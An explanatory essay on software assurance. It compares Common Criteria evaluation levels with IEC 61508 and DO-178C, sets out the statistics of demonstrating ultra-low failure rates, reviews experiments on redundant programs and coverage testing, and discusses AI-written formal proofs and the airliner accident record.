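Common Criteria deals with deliberate attacks. Government agencies from twelve countries contributed to the 2022 edition. An evaluation starts from a security target, a document in which the developer defines what the evaluators will examine, which threats it should resist, what it assumes about its surroundings and which security functions it provides. The developer also names an evaluation assurance level (EAL), which determines how deeply the evaluators will look. The volume of assurance packages in Common Criteria (2022) defines seven levels, each of which includes the work of the levels below it or a stricter version:

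| Level | Official name | Main additions | Strength of attacker that the product must resist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Independent tests and a search for publicly known weaknesses | Basic |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Basic design information, the developer's own tests and a vulnerability analysis | Basic |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller test coverage and controls against tampering during development | Basic |
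| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | More design detail and access to source code or its hardware equivalent | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Semi-formally designed and tested | Design descriptions in a precisely defined notation, and a well-structured design | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Semi-formally verified design and tested | A mathematical model of selected security policies, and a simple, layered design | High |
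| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Mathematical design descriptions and complete independent confirmation of the developer's tests | High |

The levels balance confidence against cost. Evaluators can complete EAL1 without help from the developer, and EAL2 should demand no more of the developer than good commercial practice. EAL4 is the highest level likely to be affordable for an existing product line. A product at EAL5 probably had that level as a goal from the start. EAL7 is currently practical only for products whose security functions are narrow enough for extensive mathematical analysis. A developer may add requirements to a level but may not drop one and still claim the level.

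ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), the latest edition of the volume on assurance packages, keeps all seven levels. It mainly changes terminology and corrects errors.

The evaluators' manual for Common Criteria (2022) scores attacks on the time they take and on the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment. An attack that scores up to 9 points is rated basic, 10 to 13 enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 moderate and 20 to 24 high. For example, an attack might take an expert (6 points) three to four weeks (4) with specialized equipment (4), public information (0) and unlimited access to the product (0). It would score 14, which is moderate. If the attack works, the product fails EAL5, but it can still pass EAL4, which only requires it to resist enhanced-basic attackers. The evaluators record the flaw as a residual vulnerability.

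So a product can earn EAL4 even though the evaluators know that an expert could break it within a month. This is reasonable if the buyer faces only weaker attackers. But if someone later published a tool that let an amateur carry out the attack in a day on an ordinary computer, the attack would score zero points and the product would fail at every level. The manual also notes that the point values are not mathematically proven and may need adjusting for different technologies, and that flaws that are hard to exploit separately may be easier to exploit together.

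### How a high EAL can certify a narrow claim

Raising the EAL gives evaluators more evidence about the claims in the security target, but it doesn't add claims. The introductory volume of Common Criteria (2022) lets a developer submit only part of a product, such as the encryption processor on a chip. Suppose one company gets EAL6 for the encryption chip in its phone, while a competitor gets EAL2 for an entire phone. The EAL6 certificate is good evidence that the chip protects its keys, but it wouldn't cover a flaw elsewhere in the phone that lets a malicious app read messages after the chip decrypts them. A buyer who worries about malicious apps might learn more from the EAL2 certificate.

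Assumptions can narrow the claim further. A security target might assume that users will not write down their passwords, that administrators are honest or that nobody will connect the product to an untrusted network. Evaluators accept these assumptions without testing them. If a buyer connects the product to the internet anyway, the certificate provides little evidence about what will happen. The certificate also covers only certain configurations, so switching on an extra feature can take the product outside the evaluation. Evaluators check whether a product implements its encryption method correctly, but not whether the method itself has mathematical weaknesses.

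Common Criteria has some protections against misleading claims. Developers may not present an evaluation of one part as an evaluation of the whole product, or give a product a label that would mislead buyers, such as "firewall" for a product that works securely only if everyone who connects through it is benign. Evaluators are also supposed to notice unrealistic assumptions. Customers or regulators can write a protection profile, which is a shared set of requirements for a type of product. If a buyer insists on a suitable profile, the developer has much less freedom to choose an easy target.

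These protections help, but the EAL is still not meaningful by itself. The evaluation starts from the developer's or customer's description of the security problem, so even an excellent evaluation may address a different problem from the buyer's. Buyers need to read the security target, or at least check the profile it follows, before giving the EAL any weight.

### Comparing the schemes

| | IEC 61508 | DO-178C | Common Criteria |
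| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What sets the level | The risk reduction still needed after other protections | The severity of the failure conditions that the software could cause or contribute to | A choice by the developer, a customer or a regulator, based on the expected threat |
| What the level requires | Calculated failure rates and architecture checks for hardware, recommended techniques for software | Up to 71 objectives, with independent checks for up to 30 | Design evidence, tests and a search for flaws that the assumed attacker could exploit |
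| Who checks | An assessor, who must come from a separate organization at SIL 4 | Colleagues for independent objectives, then the aviation regulator or people it authorizes | Evaluators, under the oversight of a national body |
| Whether it promises a failure rate | Yes for the safety function, but developers need not demonstrate it for the software | No | No |

SIL 4, Level A and EAL7 are the top grades in their standards, but they are not equivalent. SIL 4 means that a plant relies very heavily on one function. Level A means that a software failure could contribute to the loss of an aircraft. EAL7 means that someone chose a very deep evaluation, perhaps of a very small component. Only DO-178C ties its grade closely to the worst possible harm. Under IEC 61508, a function that guards against a severe accident can have a low SIL if the plant has other good protections, which makes sense as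 long as those protections are independent.

The schemes also give outsiders different amounts of control. A Common Criteria evaluator looks for ways to break the product, and a national body can have the evaluators present their findings, or it can repeat their work itself. Under DO-178C, the company does most of the checking, and the regulator reviews the evidence. IEC 61508 lets a separate person do the assessment at SIL 1 and requires a separate organization only at the highest level. Independence matters most when the evidence depends on judgment, such as a developer's argument that a recommended technique was unnecessary.

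IEC 61508 makes the strongest claim, but for software it requires the same kind of evidence as DO-178C. Under both standards, developers show that they followed a disciplined process and checked the results. IEC 61508 allows a company to attach a failure rate to that work, while DO-178C does not. Omitting the rate is more candid, but it leaves the safety engineer without a number to use in the rest of the analysis. Common Criteria has an additional reason not to give a number. According to its evaluators' manual, an attacker's motivation is difficult to turn into a probability of attack, except in extreme cases. Even a perfect count of the flaws in a product would therefore not show how often someone will break into it.

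## What statistics can show about very rare failures

To show by testing alone that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for several billion hours without a failure. Researchers accept this arithmetic but disagree about what other evidence could replace the missing hours of testing.

### How long a failure-free test must run

Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(-rt). A long run without failures is evidence of a low rate, because a system with a high rate would probably have failed. To claim with confidence C that the rate is below r, engineers need a run so long that a system with rate r would have only a 1 − C chance of completing it:

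e^(-rt) = 1 − C, so t = −ln(1 − C) ÷ r

For 99 percent confidence, −ln(0.01) is about 4.6. Aviation's limit of 10^-9 per hour therefore requires:

t = 4.6 ÷ 10^-9 = 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years

For equipment that acts on demand, the same formula gives a number of demands instead of hours:

| Claimed limit | Failure-free test for 95% confidence | Failure-free test for 99% confidence |
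| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^-3 per demand | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| 10^-4 per demand | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| 10^-5 per hour | 300,000 hours (34 years) | 460,000 hours (53 years) |
| 10^-7 per hour | 30 million hours (3,400 years) | 46 million hours (5,300 years) |
| 10^-9 per hour | 3 billion hours (342,000 years) | 4.6 billion hours (525,000 years) |

Accepting 95 percent confidence instead of 99 percent shortens the test by only about a third. If the system fails once during the test, supporting the 10^-9 claim at 99 percent confidence takes about 6.6 billion hours in total, even if nobody changes the system afterward.

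Engineers can test several copies of a system at once and add up the hours, but testing for very rare failures would still take too long. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a 10^-9 chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers would wait an average of 114,000 years for the first failure with ten copies, about as many as budgets usually allow, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

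### Debugging records and redundant programs

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two possible shortcuts. One is a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from how a program's failure rate falls as developers fix its faults. In data from an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08 percent after the sixth. A flight control program that handles ten inputs per second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10^-15 per input. If this program's trend continued, developers would reach that level after fixing 23 faults, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

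*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why debugging has diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. The paper cites data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A fix can also introduce a new fault. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) therefore recommends treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free time since the last fix.

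The other shortcut is redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system follows the majority. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together in about 3 out of every trillion runs, or roughly 10^-8 times per hour at one run per second. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10^-2 per hour.

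Confirming that program versions fail independently is as hard as confirming the final failure rate. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failures. Engineers who then assumed independence would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10^-10 per hour, more than 300 times too low. An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already shown that separately written programs fail together more often than chance would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so different teams' programs tend to fail on the same ones.

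Butler and Finelli call the result a "terrible bind". Society can relax its reliability requirements to levels that tests can confirm, or it can give up on confirming them by experiment.

### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini asked what an assessor should expect from a program that has never failed. They used Bayesian statistics, which start with a prior belief and update it on the evidence. To represent an assessor with little prior knowledge, they treated every failure rate λ as equally plausible. After t₀ failure-free hours, the updated belief about λ has the density t₀e^(-λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over that belief gives:

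P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(-λt) × t₀e^(-λt₀) dλ = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Its chance of lasting another million hours is only about 0.1 percent.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that this starting belief is unrealistic, since an assessor usually knows something about how developers built the program. They therefore asked what an assessor would have to believe before a 1,000-hour test to conclude afterward that the program had a 50 percent chance of lasting a million hours. In one example, the assessor had to put the chance at 46 percent before the test, so nearly all the confidence came from the prior belief.

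A developer's track record could justify a strong prior belief that its next project will meet its reliability target, but the number of earlier projects limits how strong. If all n earlier projects met their target and the assessor knows nothing else, the next one has a probability of (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) of doing so. After ten successes, that is about 92 percent. The remaining 8 percent chance of missing the target is large if failure would be catastrophic. Developers also rarely know whether their earlier products met such targets.

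### Evidence that software has no faults

One reply is that the software might have no dangerous faults at all, an idea Rushby and colleagues used to explain assurance levels. Evidence for this claim doesn't have to grow with the number of hours the software will run. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) applies this idea to a complex system A with a simple backup B, either of which can bring the plant to a safe state.

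Suppose A fails on one demand in 1,000, and B has a 1 percent chance of containing a dangerous fault. If B has no such fault, the pair never fails. If it has one, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that B fails whenever A does. Then:

P(both fail on a demand) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B has a fault) = 10^-3 × 10^-2 = 10^-5

This is safer than multiplying two failure rates. Whether B has a fault is the same on every demand, so a demand that is hard for A doesn't make a fault in B more likely. But an assessor could still be wrong about both systems for the same reason, such as a hazard that the requirements for both omit. Littlewood and Rushby suggest adding 10^-5 for shared causes, for a total of 2 × 10^-5. If the systems were better and both probabilities were 10^-4, their product would be 10^-8, but the total would still be about 10^-5. The argument therefore supports stronger claims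 than testing alone usually can, but not claims close to 10^-9. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood extend the argument to systems that run continuously, but only for failures to finish a computation on time.

Assessors also rarely have a complete prior belief about how often a program might fail. With conservative Bayesian inference, they state only the beliefs they can justify. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) explains how to find, of all the prior beliefs consistent with these, the one that gives the most pessimistic prediction.

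For example, suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that a program has no faults but has no idea how often it would fail if it had any. The program then runs for 1,000 hours without failing. The worst case is a program that fails often enough that it could well fail in the next 1,000 hours, but rarely enough that it could plausibly have survived the first 1,000. Even in the worst case, the chance of surviving another 1,000 hours is about 97 percent, and the chance of surviving another 10,000 is about 93 percent. Littlewood and Strigini's assessor, who starts with little prior knowledge, would put these chances at 50 percent and 9 percent.

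Most of the improvement comes from the assessor's initial 90 percent confidence that the program is free of faults. With no such confidence, the guaranteed chance of survival would be zero. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests basing the initial figure on how many similar systems, checked in similar ways, turned out to have no safety faults after extensive use. This is sensible, but the data are scarce. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a follow-up to their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collects evidence on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

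The argument is also a poor fit for machine learning. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that nobody can expect the software in self-driving cars to be free of faults, so assessors have to show that its failure rate is low enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a gradual way to do this, called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company starts with a limited deployment and expands it as safe operation strengthens the prediction for the next period. This limits early harm, but the public still bears some risk before the evidence exists.

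### The modest claim for Sizewell B

Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant has a computer system that shuts down the reactor in an emergency. It runs about 100,000 lines of code, and a much simpler hard-wired system backs it up. The software was originally required to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, the best figure that British nuclear guidelines of the time allowed anyone to assume for safety-critical software.

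According to Littlewood, the assessors had evidence from the development process, extensive tests and an analysis of the code with a tool called MALPAS. The analysis was the largest of its kind, but it couldn't handle some of the more complex code. The tests did not represent the demands that the reactor would make, so the assessors couldn't use them to calculate a failure rate. The experts agreed that the evidence supported a claim of only 10^-3 failures per demand. After re-examining the safety case for the whole plant, they found that this was enough. After licensing, engineers tested the software statistically, on the scale that a claim of 10^-4 requires.

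The plant could accept a weaker claim for the software because it also had the hard-wired backup. However, Littlewood and Strigini report that the whole protection system needed a failure probability of 10^-7 per demand. With 10^-3 for the software, Littlewood and Rushby's method would require at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a design fault in the backup, and almost no risk of both systems failing from a shared cause. The 10^-5 they suggest allowing for shared causes would by itself be a hundred times the target. The weaker software claim was easier to defend, but much of the difficulty then lay in showing that the two systems would not fail together.

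### When testing can support a number

Testing works better for software that does something simple, acts rarely and runs quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input per day could reach their target after about 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Flight control software receives at least ten inputs per second, so testing it at that speed would take at least as long as real use.

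*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes an automated test system that ran 320 tests per second on each processor core. At that rate, the 4.6 million tests needed to support a failure probability of 10^-6 per demand at 99 percent confidence would take less than eight minutes on 32 cores. Some programs are small enough to test on every possible input, and Ashmore estimates that this would take less than a day for a program with about 134 million input combinations. For software that runs continuously, supporting a limit of 10^-6 failures per hour would still require 4.6 million hours of testing, which Ashmore considers barely plausible.

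Even a rough estimate can change what engineers decide to improve. Ashmore describes a system that fails if a component with a failure rate of 10^-5 fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup, which has a failure rate of 10^-2, both fail. Engineers who assume that the program almost never fails will concentrate on improving the component. If they can justify only a failure rate of 10^-2 for the program, the program and its backup together contribute 10^-4, ten times as much as the component.

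Newer methods reduce the number of tests needed by choosing them more carefully. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) combines mathematical reasoning about parts of a program with random tests of the rest. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. Estimating a failure rate of 10^-5 to within about 10 percent would normally take ten million samples. But on templates for school mathematics problems, a small set of inputs caused a disproportionate share of the errors. Sampling those inputs more heavily made it possible to estimate error rates between 0.01 and 0.1 percent to within about 1 percent of their value. This approach takes far fewer samples, but it depends on failures having a pattern that testers can find.

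### Where the assumptions break down

The test-time formula assumes that test inputs are a random sample of the inputs in service, that the system doesn't change, that one test result doesn't affect the odds of another, and that testers notice every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood show how easily a record of past service can violate these assumptions. They describe a company that wants to use an operating system for a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours, more than twice what the formula requires.

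Ladkin and Littlewood would accept the record only if inputs in the new use followed exactly the same distribution as before. Suppose a rare combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its safety job. If earlier users never sent that combination, nobody can tell from their records how often a new plant will. Very low targets make an exact match necessary. If a situation that the record doesn't cover arises in one hour in a million, the software could fail every time, adding 10^-6 failures per hour, which is ten times the maximum rate that SIL 3 allows.

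A program's surroundings can also affect whether it fails. In another of their examples, developers assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

Test results can also depend on one another. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reports that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with an unacceptable failure rate may be very likely to pass a long series of dependent tests. Its method lets assessors include their doubts about independence in the calculation.

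In their 2011 follow-up, Littlewood and Strigini noted that faster computers had made very large simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. If that program cannot detect one kind of failure, running more tests will not reveal it.

### Safe systems that nobody can prove safe

A system that engineers cannot show to be safe may still be very safe. Littlewood distinguishes the reliability engineers can achieve from the reliability they can demonstrate before use. If tests can only support a claim that the failure rate is below 10^-5 per hour, the true rate could be just below that or a million times lower.

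For example, *Design for Validation* reports that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320 even though its head of avionics admitted that the regulator could not fully verify the software. Littlewood and Rushby later wrote that Airbus flight control systems had been used very extensively with apparently no critical failure where the software had a diverse backup. That record supports the engineers' judgment, but it did not exist when regulators certified the aircraft. Littlewood also cites the Ariane 5 rocket failure as a case where equally competent engineers were wrong.

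Littlewood and Strigini reject some engineers' conclusion that asking for probabilities of design faults wastes resources and encourages self-deception. They also reject the use of their work to defend aviation's decision not to require a failure rate for software. Littlewood and Strigini argue that people who disagree about which development practices are good enough still have to argue about which will lead to fewer accidents, and that probability is the natural way to do that. They deny having set a universal limit, such as 10^-4, on what assessors can demonstrate, because that depends on the system and the evidence.

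Years of service provide some of the missing evidence. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours before retirement accumulates 60 million hours. If a particular catastrophic failure condition never occurs in that time, we can conclude with 99 percent confidence that its rate is below about 8 × 10^-8 per hour. Even at the end of the fleet's life, that bound is still nearly 80 times aviation's limit.

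## Experiments on whether stricter development gives fewer faults

Nobody can test a system long enough to confirm a very low failure rate, so graded standards depend on the assumption that more prescribed work leads to fewer failures. The most direct test would be to have many teams build the same system at different assurance levels, then count the failures. Nobody seems to have done this on a realistic scale, probably because professional teams cost too much. Researchers have instead tested single practices, or compared programs that companies had already built to different levels.

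### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

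Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the inputs. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed at once on two inputs.

The same counts show that redundancy would still have helped. The average program failed about 700 times in the million tests. If engineers had picked three of the 27 programs at random and used majority voting, at least two of the three would have failed together about 37 times on average, compared with about once if their failures had been independent. Voting would therefore have cut failures by a factor of about 19, which is useful but far less than the factor of more than 600 expected under independence.

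About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, but rounding makes them disagree in borderline cases. More than one student forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. The students' training doesn't seem to explain the overlap, because the shared faults found in a first analysis all occurred at both universities. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also shared several faults with others.

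Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper had already addressed several objections. Most of the programmers had less than a year of experience outside their degrees, and the programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long. But the tests were demanding, because each one represented an unusual event on the radar. If such events happened every ten minutes, a million of them would correspond to about 20 years of use.

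A harder objection is that the students followed no prescribed development method, so a disciplined company might have avoided the shared faults. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analyzed the faults and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would not have prevented many of them. The experiment did not compare development processes, so we can't tell from it whether a much stricter one would have. Knight and Leveson also limited their original claim, writing that their result might not extend to other programs and that redundancy could still work if engineers allowed for shared failures.

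The question is practical again because language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that N versions used to cost about N times as much as one, and that people have now started experimenting with many versions. Versions from the same model could easily contain the same mistakes, so engineers would need to measure how often the versions fail together.

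### Level A and Level B aircraft software

Andy German's article *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned*, in the defense software journal CrossTalk (2003), comes closer to comparing assurance levels. German led a group at the British company QinetiQ that advised the Ministry of Defence on certifying large military aircraft. The article covers software for flight control, engine control, anti-skid brakes and other systems, in programs of 3,000 to 300,000 lines. Analysts examined the code without running it, looking for anomalies such as variables that a program reads before setting them.

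Static analysis showed no discernible difference in anomaly rates between code built to Level A and code built to Level B of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C. Code at both levels also contained surprising amounts of dead code, which can never run. German concluded that even the most extensive testing does not remove the anomalies that static analysis finds.

This result is some evidence against the idea that Level A produces code with fewer anomalies, but only weak evidence against assurance levels in general. German doesn't report how many programs were at each level or their anomaly rates, so readers can't tell how large a difference the comparison could have missed. Levels A and B also require similar work, and the article does not compare Levels C and D, where the required work differs most. Only about 1 percent of all anomalies had safety implications, so Level A could have removed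 many of these without noticeably changing the total.

The programming language made a much larger difference:

| Language | Average lines of code per anomaly |
| --- | --- |
| C | 6 to 38 |
| Pascal | 20 |
| Ada | 40 |
| SPARK, a restricted form of Ada designed for analysis | 250 |

With differences this large, a slightly different mix of languages at Levels A and B could hide a real effect of the level. The language figures have a similar weakness, because companies that choose SPARK may also be more careful in other ways. They are still some evidence that a standard might achieve more by restricting the language than by adding tests. German also reports that code walkthroughs by independent reviewers found about 60 percent of the anomalies, which supports Level A's emphasis on independent checking.

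### Faults that the Level A coverage rule catches

In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MC/DC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite Software*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) applied MC/DC, the Level A coverage rule, to the program that controlled a scientific satellite's orientation. Engineers first tested the software against its required functions, then added tests to satisfy MC/DC. The added tests took about 40 percent of the total testing time and revealed important errors that the functional tests had missed, including some that a weaker coverage rule would not have caught.

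Staats, Gay, Whalen and Heimdahl (2012) reported less encouraging results in *On the Danger of Coverage Directed Test Case Generation*. They seeded faults in industrial avionics systems and used a tool to generate tests to satisfy coverage rules, including MC/DC. They compared these with random test sets of the same size. Satisfying a coverage rule was a poor indication of how many faults a test set would catch. Coverage helped more when they used it to supplement tests chosen in another way.

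These results are compatible. MC/DC seems useful for finding gaps in tests that engineers derived from the requirements, which is how DO-178C uses it. A developer who generates tests only to reach full coverage can satisfy the same rule but benefit much less.

### The complaint about technique lists

McDermid complained in *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* (2001) that little evidence linked prescribed techniques, such as those IEC 61508 lists for each SIL, to the safety of the finished software. Felix Redmill, a British safety consultant, argued in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (2000) that following the processes for a level does not show that the software achieves that level's failure rate.

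Defenders of the lists reply that a level is a set of practices that researchers can't usefully test one at a time. A review may catch what a test misses, and a technique that adds little by itself may be valuable when combined with others. The coverage experiments partly support this argument, because the value of MC/DC depends on where the other tests come from.

But this reply doesn't justify the lack of evidence about whole levels. Researchers could compare the full set of SIL 2 practices with the full set of SIL 3 practices without testing each practice separately, much as German compared Levels A and B. They would need fault records from many projects, along with each project's size, programming language and purpose. If defenders believe that neither individual practices nor whole levels can be tested, they have to rely on professional judgment to claim that higher levels work better.

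### A verified compiler against ordinary ones

The strictest practice in the graded standards is formal proof. The best comparison of proved and ordinary software involves compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the meaning of the program. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) puts the proofs at eight times the length of the compiler.

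Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that each have a single correct result. If two compiled versions of the same program give different results, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers.

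Csmith found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler it tested, where the compiler analyzes and optimizes the program, but found none in CompCert's proved middle stages. By early 2011, about six years of processor time had been spent testing CompCert's latest development version without making it produce wrong code. The proof did not cover the errors that Csmith had found earlier. Some were in an unproved part that read the source code, and others arose because the mathematical description of one processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction.

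This is stronger evidence than German's comparison because every compiler faced the same kind of test and the errors disappeared where the proof applied. The experiment is imperfect because CompCert also had a small expert team and performed fewer optimizations than its main competitors. A compiler is also an unusually good candidate for proof because the C language has a detailed written standard.

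### Machine-checked proofs written by AI

Formal proof has been too expensive for most software. According to German, one person can prove about five lines of code per day against a formal specification. At that rate, a program of 100,000 lines would take about 90 person-years. Autexier, a computer scientist, writes that engineers have used formal methods only where a standard requires them, such as at the higher SILs, or where failures are extremely costly.

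Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described proofs that its AI model Claude wrote for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. By comparison, verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years.

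The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned 239 of these tests into mathematical statements and proved them. Each proof establishes that the compiled test program will exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). The kernel, a small program within the proof tool Rocq, checked every proof. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that such a checker makes AI-written proofs trustworthy because it rejects any false step the model invents, and the model then has to try again.

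The proofs cover only the libraries' use in a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. They don't establish that a library's output is correct, except where an assertion checks it. For example, an image decoder that output a blank image for every photograph could satisfy a no-crash proof. Claude patched bugs in some libraries first, so those proofs apply to the repaired code. It failed to prove some other targets. The seL4 proof was much more ambitious because it showed that the kernel behaves as its specification requires, so the two costs are not directly comparable.

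The work is also some evidence that stricter methods find more faults. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzz testing had missed. One was a buffer overflow, a common security flaw, in the widely used library libexpat. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, roughly 33 for each machine instruction, which is more than any human team could have written or read.

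Less than three weeks later, in *AlphaProof Code*, Google researchers (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) verified security properties of the code library behind the messaging app Signal. These properties are closer to what users care about, and include authentication and the secrecy of past messages if an attacker later steals a key. The researchers' AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the unmodified machine code. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that nobody has proved, so people have to trust them.

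If proof becomes this cheap, standards could require it well below their top levels. IEC 61508 highly recommends formal proof only at SIL 4, and cost was much of the reason for reserving it for the most critical functions. For example, a company could prove that a SIL 2 shutdown program will not crash, and use other methods to check that it shuts the plant down at the right temperature.

### Errors in the requirements

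None of these experiments measured how often developers correctly implement a wrong requirement. Knight and Leveson rewrote their specification because an earlier experiment with the same task had run into unexpected ambiguities, and when a student's question revealed a general flaw, they sent the answer to everyone. This made it easier to isolate programming mistakes, but developers on real projects have to find the flaws in their requirements themselves. German also warns that static analysis does not prove the requirements correct.

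This gap matters more as proofs become easier to produce. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that expertise still matters, but the examples support their argument. *Who watches the watchers* describes a compression library with a proof that compressing any file under one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. That theorem alone would also hold for a program that never compressed anything.

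Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns bugs in which software breaks unwritten rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, and a proof that the software cannot crash would miss them for the same reason.

Requirements errors are also hard to study by experiment. Researchers count faults by comparing programs with an agreed right answer, such as Knight and Leveson's reference program or the C standard. A requirements error is a mistake in that answer, so a program that matches the answer is counted as having no faults. Researchers could instead give teams only a description of the plant and its dangers, have them write their own requirements, and test the resulting systems in a realistic simulation. Even then, the simulation would expose only the hazards that its designers thought to include.

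## The accident record of airliners

Airliners have now flown almost two billion hours, which provides evidence about how often complete aircraft fail that experiments on small programs can't. The accident totals support the FAA's view that its 10^-9 limit has worked, but only with respect to the combined allowance for all system failures. They can't confirm the limit for any single failure condition. On two recent aircraft types, engineers badly misjudged how often a hazard would occur or how severe it would be.

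### Accidents compared with the allowance

The regulators who derived the 10^-9 limit allowed one severe accident in ten million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), the world's commercial jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025. The implied allowance for that year is:

78.3 million hours × 10^-7 per hour = 7.8 accidents

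Boeing counts 31 fatal accidents from all causes from 2016 to 2025. In its regional tables, it attributes five of them to the failure of a system or component, two involving engines and three involving other systems or components. That is one accident every two years on average, compared with an allowance of nearly eight per year.

Jets flew fewer hours earlier in the decade, especially during the pandemic, so the allowance for the whole period is less than ten times the 2025 figure. If they averaged only half the hours of 2025, the allowance would still be about 39 accidents. This assumption is cautious, because the average number of flights over the decade was 95 percent of the 2025 number, according to the *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association.

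The count of five is uncertain. None of the five was in Asia and the Pacific, so Boeing must have put the 2018 crash of a Lion Air 737 MAX in another category, probably loss of control, even though a faulty sensor and the software that relied on it contributed to the crash. Boeing also leaves out the June 2025 crash of an Air India 787, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not determined the cause. IATA found no final report for 76 of the 203 accidents between 2019 and 2023. On the other hand, the category is broader than the target. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) includes manufacturing and maintenance problems, as well as design problems, in its definition of a system or component failure.

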